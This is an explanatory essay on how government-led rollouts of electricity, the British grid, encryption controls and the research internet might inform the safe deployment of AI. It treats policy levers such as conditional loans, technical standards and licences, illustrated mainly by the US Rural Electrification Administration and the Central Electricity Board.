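# What government-led infrastructure rollouts teach about deploying AI safely

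## What it means for a government to lead a rollout

A technology's rollout is public-led when a government mainly sets its pace or terms, whoever does the building. Governments have shaped the spread of electricity, natural gas, nuclear power and the early internet in this way, sometimes by building the equipment themselves, sometimes by lending money to those who did, and sometimes only by writing the rules. With artificial intelligence (AI), a few companies have so far mostly decided what to build, when to release it and who may use it.

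Governments have begun to intervene in AI, and people who want further intervention often cite an older technology as a model. Vermeer (2024) notes in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the research organisation RAND, that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has suggested an international body for AI similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Whether such comparisons are useful depends on what past governments controlled and what that control achieved.

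Whether a government leads a rollout depends on who makes the decisions. In late November 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, delayed its next major model by six weeks to strengthen safeguards against hacking. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company might wait longer if its safety work was not good enough by January, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). That delay is firm-led because the company chose it and can change it. If a ministry had ordered the same delay, it would be public-led.

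### Late regulation and plain subsidy

Regulation often arrives after firms have already spread a technology. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of the state's governor, names seat belts, building codes and pesticide rules as examples of good regulation that supported both innovation and public trust. But carmakers were already selling cars when seat belt rules arrived, and they, not governments, had decided how many to build and how fast.

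A government that leads a rollout can change a technology's design more easily than a regulator who steps in later, but it knows less about the risks. Vermeer describes this problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology's design is easy to change while it is new but difficult to change by the time its risks are plain. One of Vermeer's examples is the Domain Name System, which turns website names into network addresses. A different design at the start might have made it harder for authoritarian governments to censor the internet.

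Money alone doesn't make a rollout public-led either. *Industrial Policy with Conditionalities* (Mazzucato and Rodrik, 2023) distinguishes incentives from conditions by what the government asks for in return. Paying firms to export more is only an incentive. A condition requires something the payment does not itself reward, such as higher wages, worker training or cleaner production. In the 1960s, South Korea and Taiwan gave firms cheap credit and tax breaks on condition that they met explicit export targets, while Latin American governments that protected their domestic industries left their terms implicit, if they set any.

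This distinction isn't always clear, as Mazzucato and Rodrik admit. A rule about who qualifies for support can change a firm's behaviour just as a contract clause can, if the firm adopts a clean technology to qualify. A big enough subsidy can also set the pace of a rollout with no terms attached.

Real cases mix government and private leadership. Mason (2023), in *Industrial Policy*, treats state direction as a matter of degree, from direct engagement to influence at arm's length, and a single technology can move along that scale. The US Department of Defense funded the research behind the internet. The National Science Foundation then ran the internet's main network through the 1980s, and in 1995 it stopped paying and private firms took over.

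### Seven levers

Scholars of public policy have compiled long lists of government tools. One, in the table at the end of Department of Justice Canada's *There Ought to Be a Law!*, has 62 entries. Seven tools are enough to describe most technology rollouts.

- Money with conditions, or conditional finance, means public money, loans or equipment that go only to those who accept stated terms. The partnership between Oxford University and the drug company AstraZeneca joined a non-profit condition to advance purchase guarantees, and it supplied 2.6 billion vaccine doses to 170 countries, as Venugopalan recounts in a review of recent work on industrial policy.
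- Ownership of a bottleneck. A bottleneck is a part of a system that every user or supplier depends on, so whoever controls it can set terms. When the NSF ran the internet's backbone, it directed the regional networks to go out and find commercial customers.
- A technical standard is an agreed specification that lets equipment from different makers work together. TCP/IP, the shared rules for moving data that American defence money helped to develop, allowed networks of quite different design to join up.
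- A safety code with inspection. The code is a set of written rules for building and operating something safely, and it binds only if a law, an insurer or a buyer requires it. A building inspector who can refuse to pass a badly wired house gives the code its force.
- A licence is a rule that an activity may not start until an authority permits it. A power company needs one before it starts up a nuclear reactor.
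- A schedule fixes when the work happens and in what order. British gas authorities switched homes to natural gas district by district.
- A duty to serve everyone, or universal service, obliges a supplier to reach people on similar terms even where it loses money on them, like a post office that delivers to a remote farm for the price of a city letter. South Korea's free AI service carries the idea over to AI.

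Each lever depends on resources the government must already have. Christopher Hood and Helen Margetts's scheme, described in IPPA's *The Policy Instrument Approaches* (2017), groups these resources into four types: a central place in networks of information, legal authority, money, and an organisation with people and skills. Licences rely on legal authority and conditional finance relies on money, but both also need staff who can check what firms are doing, as do safety codes.

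Venugopalan concludes from the cases Mazzucato and Rodrik collected that conditions on public support work when they are clear, monitored and enforced. Italy's Law 488/92, which subsidised investment in poorer regions, had sensible conditions on paper, but political favouritism and, in some places, organised crime undermined it in practice. Mazzucato and Rodrik argue that an effective state has to be close enough to firms to learn what they know and independent enough to discipline them. Closeness and independence are hard to combine, and much of the trouble in public-led rollouts comes from having only one of them.

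### Frontier AI, deployment and compute

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write a letter, summarise a report and produce computer code, whereas older AI programs did a single job. Developers train such a model by running enormous quantities of text, images and other data through it and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights or parameters, until its output improves. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), the first stage of training needs the most computing power and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Developers then refine the model for particular uses, partly by rewarding good answers. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

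Compute means the chips and data centres needed to train and run AI models. Every answer a model gives uses some, and newer "reasoning" models use more because they work through intermediate steps before replying. Compute is also the most physical part of AI. Vermeer finds that governments have had far more trouble controlling information and know-how than controlling objects, so people looking for a bottleneck in AI tend to start with the chips.

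Deployment means making an AI model available to selected users or to the public. A company can deploy a model internally, for its own staff, while outsiders know little about it. It can also sell access through an app, or through an interface that lets other companies' software send requests to the model. In both cases the model stays on computers that the developer controls, and the developer can switch it off. If the developer instead publishes the model's trained parameters, making it an open-weight model, anyone with enough compute can run it and nobody can recall the copies.

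Private companies produced over 90% of the notable AI models of 2025, according to the United Nations University (UNU), and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing basic facts about several of their largest systems, such as dataset size. Those three American companies make the strongest models on public sale. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second on its intelligence index in November 2026 and described Google as speeding up its releases. Chinese companies lead in open-weight models. Kimi K3, from China's Moonshot AI, ranked fourth on the same index in the summer of 2026, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. The companies choose their own release dates and customers, although the United States government now vets the strongest American models before wider release, a step that O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic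 limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*, called unprecedented.

### Four questions for every case

Comparing a power line with a chatbot is useful only if we ask the same questions about both. Four are enough: what the government controlled, how it enforced its terms, what the rollout achieved, and what harm it caused or missed. Political scientists often compare a handful of cases this way, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) does so for six existing arrangements for governing AI.

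Mazzucato and Rodrik separate two tests of what a programme achieved. The first is whether firms did anything they would not have done anyway. The second, which they call much tougher, is whether the result was worth what the public paid for it, and a programme that passes the first test can still fail this one.

American policy on encryption, the scrambling of data so that only the intended reader can use it, illustrates these questions. Vermeer presents it as a cautionary tale. In the 1970s academics invented public-key cryptography, which opened strong encryption to ordinary business. The government responded by classifying encryption products as munitions and controlling their export. Through national security review, it blocked the export of strong products unless their makers arranged a spare key for authorised requests.

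U.S. export controls very likely slowed the worldwide spread of strong encryption, but the determined users who most worried the intelligence agencies got it anyway. American software firms seem to have lost sales to foreign rivals. The rules also encouraged manufacturers to build weak "export-grade" options into technical standards. As late as 2023, this practice was found to have caused security holes in a radio standard that emergency services use in many countries. Most of the controls were gone within a few years of a critical 1996 report by the National Academies.

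Vermeer defines a governance failure as a bad outcome that follows from a breach of existing controls. Export-grade encryption doesn't fit that definition, because the damage came from rules that the firms obeyed. The question about harm must therefore cover harm caused by following the rules, as well as people and hazards the planners never considered.

### Why these cases, and what they leave out

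Together, the historical cases cover all of the levers. American rural electrification relied on loans with conditions, while the British electricity grid and the American research internet relied on standards set by whoever built the network. Civil nuclear power shows the use of licences. British gas conversion and Australian home insulation both concern speed, with very different results. Steam boilers fit the definition only loosely, because the safety code came after the explosions, when boilers were already in wide use. They are included because they show how a written code becomes binding. The American, South Korean and Chinese cases show governments trying some of the same levers on AI.

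People writing about AI compare it to nuclear technology so often that the nuclear case would be hard to leave out. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that make the comparison, many of them about weapons and treaties, and argues that it is useful for policy even where the technologies differ substantially. Bommasani and colleagues are more cautious about historical cases in general, expecting recurring patterns but never exact repeats.

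Any such list is biased toward successes, because people mostly remember the rollouts that worked. A grid that got built is still there, but few people write the history of a scheme that ran out of money in its second year. The literature on conditional support has the same bias. *Industrial Policy Conditionality* takes its good historical examples from East Asia in the 1980s and 1990s, when countries there were catching up with technologies that already existed elsewhere. Mazzucato and Rodrik drew mostly on rich countries because those had the detailed records. Their sample includes some disappointments, such as Scotland's auction of sea-bed rights for wind farms, which capped the price. By some estimates, comparable British and American programmes earned up to 18 times as much.

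Judgments of even the famous successes change over time. In 1993 the World Bank concluded that selective support for industries "generally did not work". In 2026 its researchers credited South Korea's push into heavy and chemical industry with making the economy an estimated 3% larger in the long run. The conglomerates that grew up under that system also gained monopoly power and political influence, and the state had to bail them out repeatedly, as Venugopalan notes. A case study that ended in a bailout year would have read differently. One successful rollout is good evidence that a policy can work, but we can't infer much from it about how often the policy does.

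## Rural electrification in the United States: public loans with conditions

In 1930 about 85% of American non-farm households had electricity, but fewer than 10% of farms did, according to Lewis and Severnini (2017), *Short- and Long-Run Impacts of Rural Electrification*. The share of farms with electricity was still only 10.9% in 1935, when the federal government created a lending agency, the Rural Electrification Administration (REA). By 1956 the farm share was 96%, according to Ali, *The Legacy of the Rural Electrification Act*. The REA lent money, mostly to cooperatives, which are non-profit companies owned by their customers, and did not own the lines itself. Its loans set terms for the price of power, the design of the lines and the borrower's bookkeeping.

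### Why the power companies passed farms by

The main obstacle was distance. A 1925 trade estimate that Lewis and Severnini quote put 50 to 200 customers on a mile of line in a city and three on a mile in the country. Power companies usually asked farmers to cover the extra cost. *Rural Lines—USA*, the Rural Electrification Administration's own history, gives the usual charge as $2,000 to $3,000 a mile for construction alone. Farmers who got service then paid about twice the city rate, according to Malone (2001) in *Commonalities*.

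The companies had some evidence that rural lines lost money. In the 1920s their trade association built lines to 359 rural families and lost $8,000 on a $94,000 investment. But in an experiment at Red Wing, Minnesota, between 1923 and 1928, farms used 50% more electricity than the planners had predicted. Those farms had free use of appliances and machinery, so the result mostly showed how much power farmers would use if they didn't have to pay for the equipment.

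Other countries had gone much further by 1935. About 85% of farms in Denmark and 90% in Germany had power, according to a 1945 US Department of Agriculture (USDA) plan for post-war electrification. American farms were more spread out, which explains part of the gap. Morris Cooke, the engineer who became the REA's first head, thought inflated cost estimates explained some of the rest. In 1933 he published a tally of the labour and materials in a rural line that came to $300 to $1,500 a mile less than the companies claimed.

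### The companies turn down the terms

President Franklin Roosevelt created the Rural Electrification Administration (REA) by executive order in May 1935, with $100 million from an unemployment relief programme. Morris Cooke, its first administrator, insisted that it make loans rather than grants and be free to use skilled workers, and by August it operated more like a bank. He expected the power companies to do 90% of the job. He told one organiser that running a utility was too complicated for rural people, according to *Bias Against Rural America Hampered Electrification*.

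A committee speaking for most of the private industry replied to Cooke that very few farms needing electricity for major farm work still lacked it, although 89% of farms had none. It offered to take the full $100 million, and Cooke declined. The few individual companies that applied proposed rates he thought farmers couldn't afford, and his first four loans went to three cooperatives and a town. The companies were willing to take public money but not to accept the condition on rates. In Mazzucato and Rodrik's terms, that condition separated the programme from a plain incentive.

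The Rural Electrification Act of May 1936 gave preference to non-profit and public borrowers. Companies could still apply, and one from Florida was among the first borrowers. About 90% of the money went to cooperatives, according to *Flip the Switch* (Kitchens and Fishback, 2013), a working paper published as a journal article in 2015. The Rural Electrification Administration (REA) could lend for up to 25 years to bring power to people who lacked it and lived outside towns of more than 1,500. Interest followed the government's long-term borrowing rate and ranged from 2.46% to 3% in the early years, when most loans of this type cost about 6%. The REA's head had to certify that each loan was reasonably secure and that the borrower could repay it on time.

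### How farmers got a loan

The first step was to find members. In one western state in 1939, ten men advertised a meeting in the county paper, and so many people came that the organisers had to find a bigger hall. Each household paid $5 to sign up, and the REA was likely to lend if organisers could find three members per mile. Five dollars was a lot of money on a Depression farm, and one South Carolina organiser sometimes took $2 in cash and a promissory note for the rest.

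Next the members had to incorporate, which was difficult because most states had no law that clearly allowed an electric cooperative. In 1937 the REA's lawyers drafted a model law, and 23 states had acted by 1940. The model law exempted cooperatives from the state commissions that regulated power companies, on the theory that customers who own their supplier don't need protection from it.

To apply for a loan, a cooperative needed a lawyer, an engineer, a map, drawings and a source of wholesale power. The power source mattered most because buying power made up about 75% of a cooperative's payments. A difference of a fraction of a cent per kilowatt-hour could decide whether a project was sound, so the REA refused loans where the wholesale price was too high. If a cooperative couldn't buy power at about one cent per kilowatt-hour, the agency sometimes lent it the money to build a small generating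 station.

Members also had to collect easements, signed permissions to run a line across someone's land. The REA would not let borrowers use loan money to buy easements from their own members, so volunteers went from farm to farm asking for them. By 1941 cooperatives had gathered more than a million. Some owners feared that signing would mortgage their land to the US Treasury.

The conditions continued after the REA made a loan. The REA reviewed construction plans, approved the choice of manager and accountant, and trained both. It also taught standard bookkeeping so that it could follow every borrower's finances. This oversight required staff, and the REA grew from 99 employees in 1935 to 788 in 1939. Offering public compute on conditions would also require staff for oversight.

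A cooperative in Douglas County, Minnesota, took nearly two years to connect its first farms. It incorporated in November 1935, sold shares at $2.50, and received $50,000 in July 1936 to build 56 miles of line, according to MNopedia. That is about $890 a mile. The first 45 farms got power in September 1937.

### What a mile of line cost each farm

REA engineers set out to make rural lines cheaper. Stronger wire allowed longer gaps between poles, which cut the number of poles from about 30 a mile to 18. The engineers also dropped the wooden crossarm on simple lines and standardised most of the equipment. Construction crews worked like a moving assembly line, with one team marking where the poles would go, another digging holes and others following with poles and wire. A good crew could finish three miles in a day. The REA could spread these designs because it controlled the loans.

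By the agency's figures, a mile of rural line cost $1,500 to $2,000 before the REA, $941 on its first nine projects in 1936, and less than $825 by 1939. With three farms to the mile and a 25-year loan, the effect on each farm looks like this, using the top of the earlier range:

| | $2,000 line | $825 line |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the line per farm | $667 | $275 |
| Monthly payment at 6% interest | $4.30 | $1.77 |
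| Monthly payment at 3% interest | $3.16 | $1.30 |

The better line design saved a farm more than the lower interest rate did. At 6% interest, the new design cut the monthly payment by $2.53, and lowering the rate to 3% saved another 47 cents. Without a loan, a farmer would have needed $667 in cash up front.

Estimates of the saving vary. The magazine Asterisk gives the companies' own minimum cost as $1,356 a mile, and MinnPost (2017) reports that the cost had fallen to $600 by 1939. Even the most conservative comparison, between $1,356 and the REA's first average of $941, gives a saving of about 30%.

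The REA's engineers worried that lines built cheaply would be flimsy. In 1938, the worst sleet storm in local records struck eastern Iowa, bringing down more than 5,000 telephone poles and breaking telephone wires in over 200,000 places. The REA-financed lines in the area had 200 breaks and one snapped pole, though another 17 miles of poles fell over and had to be put up again. This is the agency's own account of a single storm, but the storm was a real test of the lines.

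Each farmer also had to wire the house and barn, at an average cost of $70. The REA organised group contracts that cut this to about $55. It could also lend for wiring and appliances, but such loans made up only 2.5% of its lending by 1945. Other federal agencies did more to help with these costs. The Electric Home and Farm Authority, for example, offered cheap credit only to people who bought tested and labelled appliances and whose utility charged rates it had approved.

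The REA's history treats house wiring mainly as a cost to bring down and danger mainly as a fear to overcome. Some new customers kept their sockets plugged so that the electricity wouldn't leak out. But the danger had been real on the lines that farmers built for themselves before 1935. *Rural Electrification Before REA* describes one group of farmers who put up $175 each and strung their own wire. When a house mover died lifting a span, each farmer paid $20 towards compensation.

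### The farms that had to wait

Requiring loans to pay for themselves kept defaults low, but it also excluded people. A Georgia farmer who tried to join for $5 learned that he lived too far from the line and would have to pay $165 for an extension. He moved his house to the line for $50 and came back a week later with his $5. Most people in his position went without electricity. Kitchens and Fishback found that loans favoured counties close to existing power lines and stations, where power was cheaper to deliver.

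In January 1944, after nearly nine years of the programme, 3.54 million farms, more than half the national total, had no electric service. USDA blamed "skimming the cream", the practice of connecting the dense and prosperous areas first. This left scattered farms that were expensive to serve, with no cheaper customers nearby to offset the cost. The alternative was area coverage, which meant planning a system for everyone in a district from the start, so that customers on busier roads helped to pay for lines on sparser ones.

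Area coverage had been a goal from early on, but it often didn't pay with 25-year loans at up to 3% interest. In 1944 Congress passed the Pace Act, which fixed the rate at 2%, extended the term to 35 years and made the REA's lending powers permanent. Cooperatives then widely adopted area coverage, and lines reached the Dakotas and the ranches of Montana. In effect, the government paid for nearly universal service through easier loans. If the law had required cooperatives to serve every farm in 1936, when they had 25 years to repay, some would probably have gone bankrupt.

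### Spite lines and the yardstick

Some power companies fought the cooperatives. They sent people to farmers' meetings to ask loaded questions about who would be liable for the debts, although a farmer risked only the $5 fee. They bought newspaper advertisements and pressed for heavy taxes on cooperatives. Their most damaging tactic was the spite line, a power line built almost overnight into the best part of a planned cooperative's territory.

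Spite lines worked because a rule meant to prevent wasteful competition barred cooperatives from signing up people in areas a company already served. Suppose a planned cooperative had 300 farms along 100 miles of road, exactly three to the mile. If a company built 10 miles of line to the 60 most closely packed farms, the cooperative would be left with 240 farms on 90 miles, or 2.7 to the mile, and might no longer qualify for its loan.

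But competition also pushed the companies to improve. Welton's *Yardsticking It to the Man, Then and Now* explains that Roosevelt and his allies thought of public power as a yardstick. A publicly owned supplier would show what electricity ought to cost, and a private company that fell short would have to improve or be replaced. USDA reported in 1945 that most companies supplying rural customers had followed the cooperatives' example and eased their terms. According to the REA's history, suggesting a loan for a generating station was sometimes enough to lower the wholesale price.

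Both claims come from the agencies that ran the programme. The comparison was also not quite fair, because cooperatives borrowed at government rates and were exempt from state regulation in many places. A company that matched their service might still have been unable to match their price. Welton argues that the companies' resistance stayed limited because they had little to lose in places they had chosen not to serve. Taking over their existing customers would have met much stronger resistance.

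### What changed on the farms

The table shows the share of American farms with power from a central station. The figures up to 1944 are the USDA's, for January of each year. Those for 1949 and 1956 come from the REA's history and from Ali.

| Year | Farms with power |
|---|---|
| 1925 | 3.2% |
| 1930 | 9.0% |
| 1935 | 10.9% |
| 1937 | 15.3% |
| 1940 | 26.2% |
| 1942 | 38.6% |
| 1944 | 41.9% |
| 1949 | 78% |
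| 1956 | 96% |

The number of farms with power rose by about 1.8 million between 1935 and 1944. REA-financed lines served 889,000 farmers in mid-1944, so about half of the growth came from other suppliers, mainly private companies. Enthusiasts sometimes give the agency too much credit. Malone writes that cooperatives served 1.5 million farms by the end of 1938, but fewer American farms than that had power from any source.

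Kitchens and Fishback tried to isolate the effect of the loans. They compared changes in 1,377 mostly rural counties between about 1930 and 1940 with the amount the REA had lent per farm. They controlled for earlier conditions in each county, other New Deal spending and the distance to existing power lines and stations. They also found that the loans of the late 1930s were not associated with changes in the 1920s, before the REA existed, which suggests the REA had not simply picked counties that were already doing better.

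An average loan of $77 per farm, in 1967 dollars, raised output per farm by about 5%. Output per farm fell by 5% in these counties over the decade, so without the loans it would have fallen by about 10%. Land and buildings held their value better, and the loans accounted for about 13% of the fall in infant mortality. The loans had small effects on shops and factories and hardly any on population.

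The weak point is how counties got loans. Distance from the grid explained only about 3% of the variation in lending per farm, and much of the rest must have depended on whether local people organised. Farmers who could run a successful sign-up campaign may also have been better at getting through the Depression. The test on the 1920s can't rule this out, because that decade had no comparable slump.

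Lewis and Severnini avoided that problem by leaving the loans out of their analysis. They followed 2,162 rural counties and measured access to electricity by distance to the nearest large power plant. Companies and agencies chose sites for these plants based on cities' needs and construction costs, and rural customers used less than 10% of the output, so which farms ended up near a plant was close to chance. Between 1930 and 1960, counties where a new plant opened closer by kept more of their farm population and saw farmland and house prices rise, while local incomes barely changed.

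By one estimate based on the rise in land values, a typical farm would have given up 24% of its annual income for electricity, and about 60% of the benefit came from better living conditions in the home. On these figures, lines were worth building even with fewer than four farms to the mile. The 24% is rough, though. A power plant 10 miles closer raised the share of farms with power by only about a third of a percentage point and farmland values by just under half a percent, and the estimate scales up those tiny changes to a farm going from no electricity to full service.

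The long-run result is more surprising. In 2000, decades after every farm had power, counties that gained access mostly in the 1930s had 15% more people than similar counties that gained it later. Early counties near cities became suburbs, while farming grew in remote ones. Some of this growth would probably have happened in other counties otherwise, so the county gains can't be added up into a national gain. Asterisk credits the result to REA assistance, but the study measured distance to power plants, regardless of who paid for the lines.

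Both studies are good evidence that the rollout was worthwhile, but they don't show whether it was safe, because neither looked at electrical fires or accidents.

### Would the farms have got power anyway?

*Powering American Farms*, Hirsh's 2022 history, challenges the idea that power companies neglected farmers until the government stepped in. The companies quadrupled the number of farms with electricity between 1923 and 1933, and their research with universities and farm groups gave the New Deal agencies much of their knowledge. In a review, Casey Cater accepts the main point but finds Hirsh too ready to take the companies' promoters at their word. Hirsh's own research shows that the companies spent very little on rural electrification before 1935, and that fear of public power was the main reason they took an interest in farms at all.

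USDA figures show that suppliers connected about 74,000 farms a year between 1925 and 1930, in good times. By a rough estimate, if they had returned to that pace in 1935 and kept it up, about 23% of farms would have had power by 1944, compared with the 42% that actually did. Private growth might well have sped up as the economy recovered, so the gap could be smaller, but it would have had to speed up a great deal to match the 96% reached by 1956.

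The cost to taxpayers was low at first. Kitchens and Fishback put the interest subsidy at about 19% of the value of a typical loan, assuming that farmers could otherwise have borrowed at 5%. The REA's free engineering and legal help was an additional subsidy. Borrowers almost always repaid. By 1980 the agency had lent or guaranteed $35.5 billion and written off $44,478.

The loan program was hard to end. In December 1972, when nearly all farms had power, the government announced that it would end the 2% loans and charge 5%. More than 3,000 letters of protest reached Washington. In 1973 Congress accepted 5% as the standard rate but kept 2% for borrowers in hardship, and it gave the REA new powers to guarantee loans from other lenders. By the end of the 1970s the REA, which was founded to bring power to farms, was helping to finance shares in coal and nuclear plants.

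The American results also don't necessarily apply elsewhere. Masselus (2024) followed 41 communities in rural Rwanda for up to ten years after the grid arrived. Almost half of the households were still unconnected, and those with power used little of it and did not use more over time. Lewis and Severnini suggest that credit may explain part of the difference, since American families could borrow for wiring and appliances as well as for the line. Masselus concludes that economic gains alone can hardly justify such a grid, and that the case for building it has to rest on fairness.

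## The British grid and the American research internet: standards set by the builder

The Rural Electrification Administration lent money to people who built and owned their own lines. Some governments have instead built the shared part of a network themselves, which lets them decide what equipment can join it. In 1926, the British Parliament created a public board to build a national electricity grid. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the American agency that funds much university research, did the same for computer networks from 1986. Both required anyone connecting to use one technical standard, and both governments later gave up the network.

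### Six hundred power stations

In the mid-1920s British electricity came from hundreds of small, separate systems. Parliament had first regulated electricity as a kind of lighting, much like gas, and mostly confined each supplier to one town. Local councils ran two-thirds of the suppliers. When Viscount Peel introduced the government's Electricity (Supply) Bill in the House of Lords in November 1926, he described about 600 power stations, most of them very small, generating at fourteen frequencies (Hansard, 1926). Other counts of power stations from the period are lower, at 438 and 494.

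Frequency, measured in hertz, is the number of cycles an alternating current completes each second. It depends on how fast the generator turns. A simple generator spinning 3,000 times a minute produces 50 hertz, and one spinning 2,400 times a minute produces 40. Engineers can't wire two systems together directly unless their frequencies match.

A town therefore couldn't easily borrow power from its neighbour when a machine broke down, so each station kept its own spare plant. Peel put spare capacity nationwide at 62% above peak demand. Some of the best stations ran for the equivalent of less than five hours a day at full output, against about twelve in Canada. The average customer paid 1.76 pence a unit, compared with 1.53 in the United States, and Britons used less than half as much electricity per head as Americans.

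Some advanced areas used odd frequencies too. The Newcastle area was the most heavily electrified in Britain, at 600 units a head, and its power company's North Tees station ran at 40 hertz. *Electricity Supply in the United Kingdom* (1987), a chronology from the Electricity Council, the industry's national body, describes the station as one of the most advanced of its day. A national standard would therefore cost some of the best suppliers a good deal of money.

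Britain already had a frequency standard on paper. The Electricity Commissioners, an expert body set up in 1919, approved 50 hertz in 1925. They could order a supplier to change its frequency at its own expense, and the supplier could appeal only if the expense was unreasonable. Their main task was to persuade suppliers to merge their generation, but in seven years they set up only three joint authorities and four advisory boards with no real powers. This was only partly because suppliers were unwilling. During the First World War, suppliers had agreed to link up when the government urged them to, but found that they couldn't for technical and financial reasons.

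### The Weir report and the 1926 Act

In 1925 a committee under Lord Weir, an industrialist, proposed a national "gridiron" of high-voltage lines connecting a small number of efficient power stations. A Cabinet committee accepted the engineering but at first kept the report unpublished. It also warned ministers not to exaggerate the benefits, because power was only a small part of the cost of making most goods.

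Weir's committee did not recommend nationalisation. Coleman (2019), in *Security of Supply*, a doctoral thesis based on government archives, gives one practical reason: power companies had grown more prosperous since 1918, so buying them out would have cost more. The Act of 1926 instead created the Central Electricity Board. The Minister of Transport appointed its chairman and seven members, but the Board was not a government department and raised its own capital. The Treasury could guarantee loans of up to £33.5 million, though the Board borrowed without the guarantee.

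The Board built, owned and ran the main transmission lines. The Science Museum Group's *Central Electricity Board 1926* explains that councils and companies kept their power stations and sold their output to the Board. They also kept the local wires and the customers. Critics on the right called this nationalisation, though Peel pointed out that the minister in charge of the bill was president of the Anti-Socialist Union. The Labour Party voted against the bill because it did not nationalise the industry.

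Historians have mostly explained the grid as a way to make electricity cheaper. Coleman argues that the government cared more about keeping the supply going through war, strikes and accidents. In June 1925, Sir John Snell, the chairman of the Commissioners, listed security first among the purposes of linking stations. The Air Ministry also liked the plan, because a district could draw on other stations if bombers destroyed its own. But Snell didn't specify which threats he meant, and Peel argued for the bill in the Lords almost entirely on cost. The archives show that security was one of the aims from the start, but they don't clearly show that it was the main one.

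### How the Board chose which stations ran

The Commissioners drew up a plan for each region that named the "selected stations" and the lines to join them. The Board published the plan, allowed at least a month for objections, and then adopted it, with or without changes. Suppliers with obligations under the plan could appeal.

Once the lines were working, the Board told each selected station how much to generate and when. The most efficient stations ran day and night, while others ran for one or two shifts during busier hours. Suppose two neighbouring towns each need 20 megawatts overnight and 50 in the early evening. If they aren't connected, each keeps its own station running around the clock, mostly at part load. Connecting them lets the more efficient station supply both towns overnight, so the other starts up only for the evening. Engineers came to call the ranking of stations by cost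 the merit order.

The Board bought everything the selected stations produced at the cost of production, including the cost of their capital, and resold it without profit. The owner of a selected station could buy power back at the lowest of three prices:

- the Board's general tariff
- the station's own cost under the Board's direction, plus a share of the Board's expenses
- what the power would have cost if the owner had carried on alone

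This guarantee was meant to leave no owner worse off, and the Board had compulsory powers as well. If the owner of a selected station refused to cooperate, the Minister could transfer the station to someone else for roughly its original cost less depreciation. If a supplier outside the selected group could not generate more cheaply than the Board, the Board could ask the Commissioners to make it shut its station and buy from the grid. A supplier that wanted grid power as a backup might have to take all its power from the Board, but only if the Board was cheaper. Peel told the Lords that arguments worked much better with some compulsion behind them.

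The government had made one large concession to get the bill through. Once the Board had selected a station, it needed the owner's consent to drop it. Coleman suggests that this was a way to win over companies and councils with money at stake. Peel had promised a reduction to about sixty stations. In November 1936, when the Board ran six of its regions as one system, it directly controlled 112 stations, and another 45 were connected but outside its control. In 1948, Britain still had nearly 300 power stations and more than 560 suppliers.

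### Who paid to change the frequency

Changing a region to 50 hertz meant altering or replacing generators and much of the equipment customers owned. An ordinary motor, for example, turns about 25% faster when its supply changes from 40 to 50 hertz. In November 1926, the House of Commons debated who should pay for these changes (Hansard, 1926).

The government had ruled out using taxes to pay for the conversion because the benefits would go to people who used electricity. The Attorney-General also thought it unfair to charge the district that had to change. If Birmingham converted, every place that could then exchange power with it would gain, including places already at 50 hertz. So the whole industry would pay. Suppliers did the work, the Board reimbursed them with borrowed money, and the Commissioners recovered the interest and loan repayments through a yearly levy on every supplier in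 the country.

The levy was based on each supplier's revenue rather than the units it sold. A charge per unit would have fallen heavily on factories, which bought very large amounts of power at low prices. The whole industry would pay about £480,000 a year, based on an estimated cost of about £8 million, with 5% for interest and 1% for repaying the debt.

Members of Parliament also asked for compensation for business lost during the change. The Attorney-General refused because he expected suppliers to bring expert witnesses with enormous claims. He said a competent supplier could make the change very quickly, and gave the example of one that had done it between a Saturday and a Monday. But he agreed that the Board must advance the money to any supplier that asked, which mattered to Birmingham.

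The government greatly underestimated the cost of making old equipment compatible with the grid. In 1926 it expected a net cost of about £8.5 million, but by 1932 the estimate was £16.3 million (Hansard, 1932). The levy on that sum at the same 6% would come to nearly £1 million a year. The 1932 estimate was nearly as much as all the grid construction contracts that the Board had signed by January 1931, which totalled £18.2 million (Hansard, 1931). In 1932, work was under way in Central Scotland, Central England, North-West England and North Wales, North-East England, and South-West England and South Wales.

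Some suppliers objected strongly to the conversion at first, arguing that it had no technical or commercial justification, according to the Electrical Times (1944), a trade journal that by then presented it as a success. George Hardie, a Labour member, repeatedly raised a different objection. When ministers insisted that the industry was paying, he replied that the cost would end up in customers' bills (Hansard, 1929). He was right about that. The Attorney-General had admitted in 1926 that the levy would add a tiny fraction of a penny to each unit, but had argued that the grid would save more.

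The Board paid for conversion only where the grid needed it. In 1929 it refused to pay for Chelmsford because the work wasn't essential to its plans and the town stood to gain more than the conversion would cost, according to Hansard (1929). The Act also did little for people who moved house, since an appliance that worked in one town could be useless in the next. In 1942 an official inquiry reported that customers were still annoyed by the variety of local voltages, and some towns still supplied direct current, which flows in one direction and has no frequency. The Board could impose a standard on suppliers that needed its lines, but it had no similar power over local voltages.

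### What the grid achieved

Construction moved quickly once the plans were ready. The Board got its first members in March 1927, put up its first tower near Edinburgh in July 1928 and switched on the Central Scotland section in April 1930. The last of the original towers went up in September 1933. By then the Board had about 4,800 kilometres of main line and 26,000 pylons, including some in the Lake District and the South Downs, where landowners and newspapers had fought to keep them out. From January 1935 the grid was in full commercial operation in most of the country, though not yet in North-East England, where the supply had been at 40 hertz.

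The British grid's regions worked separately at first. Engineers joined them all for a few hours in October 1937, and from March 1939 the grid regularly ran as one national system.

The Electricity Council reports that spare generating plant fell from 80% of peak demand before the grid to about 15% by 1938. Meeting a peak of 100 megawatts would therefore have taken 180 megawatts of plant before the grid and 115 after it. The capital saved was three-quarters of the cost of building the grid. In 1926 Peel put the spare plant at 62%, not 80%, probably because the two figures use different dates or definitions, but the fall is large on either figure.

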